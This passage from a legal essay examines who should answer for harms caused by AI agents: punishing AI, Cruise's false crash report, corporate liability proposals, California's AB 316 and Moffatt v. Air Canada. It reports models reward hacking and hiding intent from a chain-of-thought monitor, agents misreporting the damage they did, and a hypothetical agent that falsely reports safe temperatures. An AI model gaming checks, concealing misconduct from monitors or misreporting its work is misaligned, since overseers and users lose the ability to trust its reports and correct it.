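Punishing an AI system would also harm other people. If a court ordered the deletion of an agent, the bookkeeping firm would lose a tool it had paid for, even if the firm had done nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch point out that this is a general problem with punishment, since a prison sentence also harms the prisoner's children. They recommend narrower remedies, such as reprogramming the system instead of destroying it.

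### Would punishment teach honesty?

A penalty applied in training can only respond to lies that somebody detects, so punishing the false report separately from the deletion may reward a model for lying less detectably. The argument for a separate punishment is that the report caused most of the vets' loss.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its chain of thought and flagged any plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised the first model for these plans, it cheated less at first. With more training, it learned to cheat without writing down that it intended to, so much of the cheating continued with much less evidence of it in the chain of thought.

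Rewarding honesty has produced better results, both with the simulated traders and in OpenAI's confession training. If a court ever ordered retraining, it should prefer training on honest examples to penalizing detected lies. Judges would need outside experts to check the result, because a model that had learned to conceal its lies would also appear honest.

Fining developers for every discovered lie also gives them a reason to search less for lies. Smaller fines for lies that developers report themselves would reduce this incentive.

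### How people judge machines

Convicting an AI system to satisfy the public makes little sense if the public does not think machines can be guilty. Stuart and Kneer tested whether people think so in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They gave 513 participants a story in which a human, a group or a robot knowingly risks serious harm, which either happens or does not. Participants judged all three agents about equally wrong and blameworthy, and attributed similar knowledge and desires to them. When given the option of saying that the robot "knew" only metaphorically, they generally did not take it.

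Unexpectedly, the participants blamed the robot less when a risk turned out badly, whereas people usually blame someone more. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have been reluctant to excuse the humans responsible once there was real damage.

*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) reports another experiment, in which people were about as willing to call a robot's deception a lie, and to blame the robot for it, as they were when a human deceived someone. Jurors might therefore have little difficulty with the idea that a bookkeeping agent lied to its user. But in a trial the two sides would dispute what the agent knew, which an experimenter can write into the story.

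Gabriel Lima and colleagues found more conflicted attitudes in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Across two studies with 3,559 participants, people wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not attribute mental states to them. They did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or to serve as retribution. They were also unwilling to give the agents assets or physical independence, without which a fine or a prison sentence means little. The results may differ from Stuart and Kneer's because the studies used different stories and questions, so neither study reliably predicts how a real jury would react.

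Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) reviewed research from psychology, law and other fields in *Till I can get my satisfaction* and concluded that too little is known about what would satisfy the victims of AI harm. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the legal response, whether or not it includes punishing the AI, falls short of what the public expects. The answers of Lima's participants suggest that convicting machines might not close such a gap, because people can want a punishment and still think it pointless.

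### Does a guilty machine shield its maker?

Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) supports Véliz's worry that blaming the machine will reduce the blame on people. In its experiment, 347 participants were given a story in which an AI system risked poisoning people with a new kind of fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more willing participants were to call it reckless, and the more blame they shifted to it from its user.

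Later work suggests that the result depends on how participants are asked to assign blame. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) used cases based on real events, such as software that attached racist labels to photographs. Participants blamed an AI system more if they thought it had a humanlike mind. They gave the company less blame when they had to divide it among those involved, but not when they rated each party separately.

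In many American negligence cases, jurors divide fault between the parties in percentages, which can determine how much each party pays. If jurors could assign fault to the agent, its share might come off the developer's, and the vets could not collect that share from software with no money. A criminal jury decides on each defendant separately, so convicting the agent would not necessarily help the developer.

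People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants earned more by overstating a die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When they could delegate the report by giving a machine a general goal, such as maximising profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. The general goal let them profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. If the law also treated the lie as the machine's own crime, they would have a further excuse.

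### More modest changes to the law

Abbott and Sarch conclude that the drawbacks of punishing AI systems outweigh the benefits. A court can only try a legal person, so legislators would have to make AI systems legal persons of some kind. This status could include only duties, but Abbott and Sarch fear that rights would follow. American companies began with few rights and have since won protection for political spending and religious objections.

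They prefer new offences for people, such as using AI maliciously or recklessly, or failing to design, test and monitor it responsibly. For cases that these offences do not cover, they propose that every AI system should have a "Responsible Person". They considered a public register, but even a simple program might cause harm, so nearly every program would need an entry. A default rule would be easier. For a commercial product, the Responsible Person would be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, and then the user if nobody can identify the developer.

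The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the system and would commit a crime by neglecting it, so the punishment would be for that person's own conduct. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about convicting Responsible Persons who were not at fault. To compensate victims, they suggest making the same person liable in civil law or using a tax on AI, much as the United States uses a tax on vaccines to compensate people injured by them.

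In the bookkeeping example, the Responsible Person would be the developer that supplied the agent. A prosecutor would ask whether the developer had supervised the agent properly, for instance by checking a sample of its reports against the databases they described. The false report would be evidence of poor supervision, and nobody would have to decide whether it was a lie. The default rule fits the deletion less well. The bookkeeping firm controlled the agent's access and the backups, so it would need duties of its own.

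When Abbott and Sarch wrote, they could find no high-profile Hard AI Crimes, and they said the balance might change as AI systems did more. Agents now do far more than the programs they had in mind, which strengthens the argument for changing the law. But most cases since then have involved people whose precautions a court could examine, and this supports the changes Abbott and Sarch preferred.

### Intent without guilt

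*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) rejects machine guilt but accepts a form of machine intent. It treats intent as a tool the law uses for different purposes. A court might treat an agent's conduct as intentional when deciding whether a contract binds the firm that deployed it, but not when deciding whether anyone is guilty of a crime.

They support this with two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a working server program while files, permissions and settings failed. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents regularly misled each other, for example by claiming budget limits that were not in their instructions. The evidence is limited because an AI coding agent designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human direction. Inventing a budget limit is also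 a common bargaining tactic, and much less serious than denying the loss of a client's records.

Gervais and Nay use these results to argue that firms can now foresee such behaviour, so a firm that deploys an agent in a risky setting without safeguards may be reckless. They do not use the results to show that the agents were guilty.

They argue against convicting the agent because nobody can blame or sanction it in a morally meaningful way, and because it can escape the sentence by reappearing in another form. They add that its developer or deployer would have to pay any fine, and that making the agent a legal person could help those companies avoid responsibility. They also consider the objection that treating an agent's conduct as intentional already makes it a legal person in effect. They reply that a finding of intent applies only to the legal rule in question, leaves responsibility with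 people and companies, and gives the agent no rights.

The best reply is a comparison with companies, which Gervais and Nay agree courts can convict. A company cannot suffer either, its shareholders bear the cost of its fines, and its owners can sometimes close it and start another. If these facts do not rule out convicting a company, they cannot be enough to rule out convicting an AI system. Abbott and Sarch also argue that legal culpability need not involve moral blame and that punishing a system can deter the people around it. In a Hard AI Crime, there is no reckless deployer to prosecute, so Gervais and Nay's approach would leave a death or a ruined business without any criminal verdict.

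This reply shows that an AI system could be convicted, but not that convicting it would be useful. Convicting a company affects its money and the managers who can change how it works. Convicting an agent affects neither unless the court also gives orders to a company, which it could do without convicting the agent. Gervais and Nay would accept the lack of a conviction and rely on insurance or compensation funds to pay victims such as the vets. Direct liability could give the vets both money and a conviction, but the convicted model might be one that its developer had already replaced.

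## Cruise's false crash report, and proposals to hold companies guilty for what their AI does

Convicting a company may be more useful than convicting its AI, but most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and a company has one only if the law attributes one to it. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors controlled, admitted to such a crime. One of its driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and a report to the federal government omitted the dragging. People gave the false account at Cruise, whereas Replit's agent itself misreported the damage it had done.

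### The crash and the missing detail

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan drove off. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, but its software did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators after the crash. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed their findings with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024), and the table follows their account of the day after the crash. In the table, NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for road safety.

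| 3 October 2023 | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director posts that the car moved after the collision, and tells a colleague he believes the woman was under it. The channel has 77 employees in it |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to correct what Cruise has told the press |
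| 9:05 a.m. | Staff prepare to brief NHTSA. According to the notes, the deputy general counsel considers the dragging the "biggest issue" |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff try to show NHTSA the full video, but the connection fails and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its written report, which does not mention the dragging |

NHTSA's rules required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal drafted the report and later told the investigators that he had not known about the dragging. But he sent his draft to two people who did know, the deputy general counsel and another lawyer who had been at the NHTSA briefing. During their review, "launching the pedestrian" became "deflecting the pedestrian", and nobody discussed adding the dragging.

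A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates. The third report, on 3 November, was the first to mention that the car had pulled the woman forward, which Cruise added after General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

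The first report was false because of what it left out. Unlike the agents that kept quiet about the Hugging Face attack, Cruise had a legal duty to disclose, because the rules specifically required details of what happened after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel found insufficient evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to government. The best evidence for its conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the video of the dragging almost an hour before it filed the report, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do.

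Other evidence is less favourable. Cruise's press officers kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, hours after senior leaders knew it had not. Two employees also said second-hand that a colleague had been relieved because officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles had not noticed the dragging during a separate briefing. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators.

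### The penalties and the admission

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, and the company lost its business in the state. The later fines were small by comparison. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports.

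In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility and would pay $500,000. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors will not pursue the charge if, for three years, Cruise keeps its promises, which include running a safety compliance programme and reporting on it every year. They gave Cruise credit for cooperating, publishing its lawyers' findings and parting with the employees it considered responsible. Their announcement mentions no charge against any individual.

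Less than ten months earlier, Cruise's own lawyers had found no proof of intent, which is hard to reconcile with the company's admission. Companies sometimes admit a charge because a trial would cost them more, so the admission is limited evidence of what any particular employee was thinking. It is still stronger evidence than a coding agent's apology, because it cost Cruise money and prosecutors could use it if the agreement failed. But the announcement does not identify whose intent made the company guilty.

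### How a company acquires a guilty mind

Under an American rule, an employee's intent counts as the company's, even if the employee is quite junior. The rule rests on *New York Central v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction because its staff had given illegal rebates to sugar shippers.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that courts can also add together what several employees know, citing *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. Different employees knew different facts, and the appeal court allowed the jury to treat their combined knowledge as the bank's.

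At Cruise, the engineers knew about the dragging and the paralegal knew what the report contained. Their combined knowledge would mean that the company knew its report was incomplete, even if no single employee knew both facts. But the charge also required an intention to influence the investigation, and American courts have been much more reluctant to attribute an intention to a company when no individual employee had it.

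English law has traditionally been narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price offer because the fault lay with a store manager, whom the House of Lords did not treat as the company itself. Parliament has since widened the test, so a company can now be guilty if any senior manager commits the crime while using the powers of the job (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). Cruise's paralegal would not count as a senior manager, but its deputy general counsel might.

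### If software had written the report

Suppose that Cruise's software had compiled the report from the car's data and filed it automatically. Suppose also that it had left out the dragging because its training had favoured reports that drew few questions from regulators, and that no employee had known about the omission.

The criminal charge would almost certainly have failed, because no employee would have had an intention that a court could attribute to Cruise. Adding employees' knowledge together would not have helped either. If the engineers knew about the dragging but nobody had read the report, nobody would have known that the report omitted the dragging.

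Prosecutors might have looked for someone who had used the software as an innocent instrument. That approach would cover an executive who had set it up to leave out embarrassing facts, but not one who had merely bought a reporting tool and trusted it.

NHTSA could probably still have imposed its civil penalty, which was for incomplete reports and did not depend on anyone's intention. Because that penalty was three times the criminal fine, Cruise would have saved only about a quarter of what it paid in fines. But it would have avoided admitting to a crime and being under obligations to prosecutors for three years.

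If an employee had noticed the omission and left the report uncorrected to mislead NHTSA, prosecutors could have relied on that employee's intent. This gives a company some reason not to read the reports its software files. The doctrine of willful blindness removes that advantage only if someone already suspected that the reports were false.

### Five million dollars of fish

Several proposals would hold a company responsible even if no employee had a guilty mind, and an invented case shows how they differ. An AI developer runs an agent that controls the refrigeration in a seafood wholesaler's warehouse. The developer has told it to reduce the electricity bill. One night the agent turns off the cooling for several hours, and $2 million worth of fish thaws and refreezes. The fish looks the same but is no longer safe to eat. The agent reads the thermometers and then reports that all stock stayed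 within the temperature limits.

It does the same thing on other nights and files the same report. A laboratory test reveals the problem after six weeks, and by then the wholesaler has lost another $3 million worth of fish. An honest report on the first morning would have prevented the second loss. Nobody at the developer knew about any of this.

### Treating the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes repairing the existing doctrine. As Slabe describes the proposal, Diamantis argues that the law's assumption that a company can act only through human beings is out of date. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, he would have courts treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as they treat an employee's. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

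The developer in the example controls the agent and earns fees from its work. If a human engineer would have been careless to turn off the cooling, the wholesaler could claim the full $5 million from the developer, as it could for an employee's carelessness. A criminal court might also convict the developer of fraud over the temperature reports. Prosecutors would have to show a pattern, for instance that the agent misreported unsafe temperatures at several warehouses but reported safe ones accurately.

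Slabe objects that such patterns may be difficult and expensive to prove. However, an investigator can rerun an agent many times, so prosecutors would not have to wait for it to ruin the stock of many wholesalers. Reruns of Mythos 5 could not establish what it had believed during the original attack, because they mainly showed its tendencies. That may be less of a problem for Diamantis, whose approach would measure something closer to a tendency, but it would still be a problem if the crime required knowledge of a particular fact at the time.

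Slabe's more basic objection is that this rule ignores precautions. Once the agent's conduct counts as the developer's, a developer that tested the agent for a year is as guilty as one that never tested it. The Cruise settlement suggests a partial reply. American prosecutors already apply a similar rule to companies for what their employees do, and they took Cruise's cooperation and reforms into account when they decided how to resolve the case. But a careful developer would still be guilty in law, and would depend on the prosecutor's discretion for leniency.

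An online forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a similar rule under which anyone who deploys an AI system would be legally responsible for its actions as if they had acted themselves, in criminal as well as civil law. A court would look for intent in the AI. One commenter replied that a dog's owner should pay for the stitches if it bites someone, but shouldn't be treated as if they had bitten the victim on purpose. The original poster answered that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog.

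That answer explains why a company might be liable, but it also carries over the limits of the employee rule. Another commenter pointed out that American prosecutors rarely charge a company over one junior employee's misconduct. When they don't charge the company, they can still charge the employee, who will probably lose her job as well. If they declined to charge the developer over its agent's misconduct, they would have nobody else to charge.

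### Using the system's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang would not attribute the agent's state of mind to anyone. They propose that courts use an AI system's design and records as evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and neglected. They call this approach "operational agency", and it relies on three kinds of evidence:

- The system's goals are evidence of human intent. A court would examine what the developer trained the system to maximise. If developers rewarded it for getting around copyright protection, that would suggest they meant it to infringe. A broad goal such as keeping users engaged at any cost would suggest recklessness or negligence.
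- The system's predictions are evidence of what people could have foreseen. If its log contained a warning that an action would probably break the law, the developer could not easily claim that nobody could have known.
- The system's safeguards are evidence of how much care people took. A court would compare them with safer designs that were available at the time.

A court would then draw a diagram connecting the people, companies and AI systems involved, and judge how much each connection contributed to the harm. Most of the responsibility would fall on the developer if a user gave an innocent instruction to a badly designed agent, but on the user if they had deliberately bypassed good safeguards.

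Mukherjee and Chang apply this to the Cruise crash. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. Published designs from two competitors, Waymo and Mobileye, provided for a safe stop instead, so a better response was feasible. The car's sensors had also registered the impact, and it is obvious that a person hit by a car may end up under it. Mukherjee and Chang also cite Cruise's recall of its software as proof that the company should have known about the flaw. This evidence is weaker, because a company may learn of a flaw only from an accident.

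They do not apply their method to the false report, but it would work well for a report of that kind. In the fish case, a court could ask whether the developer's training had rewarded reports that customers liked. It could see from the log that the agent had read an unsafe temperature before it reported a safe one. It could also ask why nothing checked the agent's reports against the thermometers.

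To decide whether a missing safeguard was careless, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that the developer's own risk assessment gave a 2% chance per year of a serious cooling error, and a 1% chance of an error that the agent also misreported. The developer could have taken two precautions.

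An automatic check of the reports against the thermometers would have cost $10,000 a year. It would have stopped a false report from causing the second loss, though it would not have prevented the first. Its expected benefit was $30,000 (1% × $3 million), more than its cost, so leaving it out was negligent.

Having an engineer approve every change to the cooling would have prevented both losses, but it would have cost $90,000 a year, more than the expected benefit of $70,000 (2% × $2 million + 1% × $3 million). Leaving it out was therefore not negligent.

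On these figures, the developer owes the wholesaler $3 million for the later loss, which resulted from the false report, but nothing for the first $2 million, unless their contract provides otherwise. The court would not have to decide whether the agent lied, because the check would have caught the false report whether it was a lie, a mistake or an invention.

Mukherjee and Chang say their approach is not strict liability, because it assigns no fault for harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But they also suggest that a developer who trains a system on data describing a risk cannot later claim to have been unaware of it. Language models learn from much of the internet, which describes almost every risk, so this suggestion, taken literally, would leave very little that a developer could call unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave it to the courts to set the limits.

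Mukherjee and Chang also answer the objection that more liability would discourage innovation. They argue that uncertainty discourages it more, and that a clear standard would let careful developers defend themselves with their own records and buy insurance more cheaply. This is persuasive for developers with good records. However, the same records could be used to convict a developer of ignoring a warning, so some developers might prefer systems that log less. Mukherjee and Chang want legislators to require thorough records for high-risk systems. Without that requirement, their method could reward the developers who kept the fewest records.

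### Failing to prevent harm

After the attack on Hugging Face, Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposed that a developer should answer for its own failure to prevent harm rather than for a crime its AI had supposedly committed.

His model is the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it can prove it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offence does not help prosecutors when an AI agent makes the false statement, because they must still prove that a person committed fraud.

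Slabe therefore removes the underlying crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed it. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The company could avoid conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The AI system's knowledge and intentions would be irrelevant.

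American law has some precedents for separating the act from the fault in this way. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to show that he took part in the violation, but an officer in his position could defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

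In the fish case, prosecutors would prove the loss and trace it to the agent. The developer could probably justify not having a human approve every cooling change, but it would struggle to explain why it had not spent $10,000 on checking the reports. If the court convicted the developer, it could fine the company and order it to build a compliance programme under supervision. The wholesaler might still have to bring a civil claim to recover its money.

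The false report would raise the harm from $2 million to $5 million, which would be decisive if the threshold lay between those amounts. It would also make the developer's checks on its agent's honesty a central issue at trial. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the report was a lie.

A defence of reasonable precautions may encourage paperwork more than safety. The forum post argues that holding companies fully responsible regardless of fault makes them reduce harm, whereas a fault rule leads them to invest in "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". Cruise, for example, had written procedures for handling a serious accident, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned them that night because they took too much manual work. If Slabe's offence had been in force, those procedures should have counted for little as a defence.

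Slabe replies that a trial would test the safeguards in public, with evidence. He also argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He concedes that offences of this kind rarely lead to convictions, but says their purpose is to change how companies behave.

Requiring a company to prove its own innocence is also controversial. Slabe justifies it by arguing that the company holds the evidence. This is convincing for a developer with complete logs of its agent's work, but less so for a firm that only rents the agent. The offence he proposes may not even apply to such a firm, since the defendant must have both developed and deployed the system. It would then not cover the bookkeeping firm with the empty customer table, even though that firm controlled the agent's access and the backups.

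### Paying without fault

Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, would hold AI developers strictly liable in civil claims, without requiring a guilty mind or even carelessness. According to Slabe, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it injures a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

If the refrigeration agent counted as advanced AI of this kind, the wholesaler would only have to prove that the agent caused the losses, and the developer would owe the full $5 million. The false report would matter because it led to the last $3 million of the loss, but the agent's reason for making it would be irrelevant.

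Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability where the aim is compensation, but he argues that it is not enough, because paying damages does not mark the developer's conduct as wrong and victims may decide against suing, as Hugging Face did. He also argues that criminal strict liability would deter careful developers along with careless ones, and that AI has far more beneficial uses than most activities subject to strict liability. The concern about deterring careful developers also applies to civil claims if the damages are large enough.

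Defenders of strict liability can answer that careful developers would cause fewer accidents and so pay less over time. One commenter on the forum post also argued that strict liability removes a reason for developers to avoid studying their agents. If developers are liable only when they are negligent, an internal study showing that an agent misreports its work can later be used against them. Under strict liability they would owe damages anyway, so they lose nothing by running the study and may prevent an accident. This is a significant advantage over operational agency, which depends on records that developers might choose not to keep.

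The table compares the four rules for the fish case.

| Rule | What must be proved | Who pays | Does the false report make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as employee (Diamantis) | The developer controlled the agent and benefited from it, and the agent fell short of what the law expects of an employee. A conviction also needs a pattern that shows the required state of mind | The developer pays $5 million, and a fine if convicted | Yes. It could be a crime in its own right, and prosecutors might have to show that it was a lie |
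| Operational agency (Mukherjee and Chang) | People at the developer were at fault, judging by the agent's goals, predictions and safeguards | The developer pays $3 million, on the figures above | Yes. The developer's only fault was failing to check the reports, whether or not they were lies |
| Failure to prevent harm (Slabe) | Prosecutors prove the harm and its link to the agent. The developer must prove that it took reasonable precautions | The developer pays a fine. The wholesaler may need a separate claim | Partly. It increases the harm and puts the checks on reports at issue, but nobody has to prove a lie |
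| Strict liability (Weil) | The agent caused the loss | The developer pays $5 million | Only because it caused the last $3 million of the loss |

The difference between a lie and a mistake matters only under the first rule, and only for a criminal conviction. The wholesaler would do best under the first and last rules, but strict liability would require much less evidence for a $5 million claim.

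Strict liability also gives the developer a strong reason to catch false reports early. The later loss averaged $500,000 a week, so discovering the problem after two weeks would have saved the developer about $2 million. But this incentive depends on the wholesaler eventually finding out. If the developer discovered the false reports before anyone had tested the fish, it could avoid a large claim by saying nothing. Making developers pay for all the harm their agents cause therefore makes them more tempted to hide it, unless they also face a penalty for hiding it. NHTSA's rules gave Cruise a duty to report, and Cruise paid most of its fines for breaking that duty, although a human driver had caused the first collision.

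## Laws that keep responsibility with people and companies

None of the four rules compared in the spoiled fish case would make the refrigeration agent pay or stand trial. Legislators in the United States and Europe have so far not made AI systems legally responsible either. California has gone further. Since 1 January 2026, its statute AB 316 has barred companies from defending themselves in civil lawsuits by blaming their AI.

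### What AB 316 forbids

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant "may not assert" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the lawmaker behind the statute, mainly had chatbots in mind. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

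Negligence law sometimes excuses a careless defendant if an independent event breaks the link between the carelessness and the injury. If a builder leaves a trench uncovered and a stranger throws someone into it, the builder may not be liable because of the stranger's act. Without AB 316, an AI company could try to use the same defense by arguing that its software acted independently.

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of AB 316 written for the final vote, gives an example of how the law applies. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars but skips safety tests to save money. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause. The pedestrian still has to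 show that the design or testing was careless.

In the bookkeeping example, neither the developer nor the firm could defend itself against the vets by arguing that the agent had decided by itself to report that the records were intact. But the statute still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". The developer could therefore point out that the bookkeeping firm had given the agent too much access and kept backups for only a week.

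The developer probably could not ask jurors to assign some of the fault to the agent. Software is not obviously a "person or entity", and saying that the agent was 40% to blame comes close to the forbidden argument. If California made AI agents legal persons, it would be much less clear that the developer could not do this, and the vets might lose money as a result.

AB 316 may remove fewer defences than its supporters hoped. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), business groups feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025, the Senate responded by amending the bill to list the defences that remain. The Assembly's final analysis still describes the bill as ruling out the argument that the AI acted unforeseeably, but the amended text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A company can no longer argue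 that its AI acted on its own, but it can still make the better argument that nobody could have known what the AI would do.

TechNet, an industry group, warned that AB 316 would create strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) rejected this, and the statute's text supports the committee, since plaintiffs must still prove everything they had to prove before. The statute therefore does not close Matthias's responsibility gap. If everyone involved took reasonable care, a negligence claim still fails under AB 316.

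The committee called AI systems tools and "not responsible actors", but it left hard questions open, including how a claim that requires intent, such as fraud, would work if an AI made the false statement. It also left open whether the owner of a rogue agent could argue that the agent had acted outside its job, as employers sometimes argue about their staff. A court would have to decide whether that is a separate defence or a rewording of the forbidden one.

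The first known use of the statute in court is the non-profit LASST's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm". No court seems to have ruled on the point by early December 2026. OpenAI might reply that the section concerns harm to "the plaintiff", and that its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which is not a party to the suit. LASST would then have to persuade the court that the staff time and money it diverted count as harm the AI caused.

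### The airline's chatbot

California's lawmakers found no defendant who had escaped liability by blaming an AI, but they cited a Canadian case as an example of an attempt. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot incorrectly stated that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares.

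In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia said that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

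The tribunal described Air Canada's argument with the words "separate legal entity", although the Senate's analysis quotes a news report that attributes the words to the airline. Air Canada seems to have offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it, so the case is a weak test of what a well-prepared defendant could do with the argument. The decisions of a small-claims tribunal also do not bind other courts.

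The case is more useful for how it treats a machine's false statement. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the tribunal's findings: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the statement was untrue, the airline made it negligently, and Moffatt relied on it and lost money. None of these findings depends on what the chatbot believed. The airline was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

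The chatbot had also linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada said that Moffatt should have read it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. By that reasoning, Lemkin was perhaps too hard on himself when he told Fortune that he should have challenged what Replit's agent said. The reasoning is less helpful to an outsider such as Hugging Face, because it never relied on anything OpenAI's agents said.

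### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament considered making some robots legally responsible for damage. It asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, and it concerned compensation, not guilt or punishment.

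More than 150 specialists in law, robotics and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal status would fit. A status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights. A status modelled on companies or trusts would need people to act for the robot, so responsibility would lead back to those people.

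Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that companies could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A developer could give an electronic person very little money and leave victims to claim against it instead of the developer. Diamantis proposes treating an AI system as its company's employee, which avoids this problem because the company would pay.

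Compulsory insurance would also protect victims, but legislators could require manufacturers to buy it without creating electronic persons. In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission similarly found that the law could trace harm from even fully autonomous technology to existing persons. In October 2020, the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates no electronic persons.

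Some American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025, House Bill 469, would also declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property or running companies, and hold owners and developers responsible for harm the systems cause.

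The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws would block Hallevy's direct liability model, because a court cannot try something that is not a legal person. They largely leave open who should pay instead. They also don't stop a court from using an agent's transcript as evidence of what the agent had registered, just as a dog's known temper can be evidence against its owner without making the dog a defendant.

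### Deception that a developer must report

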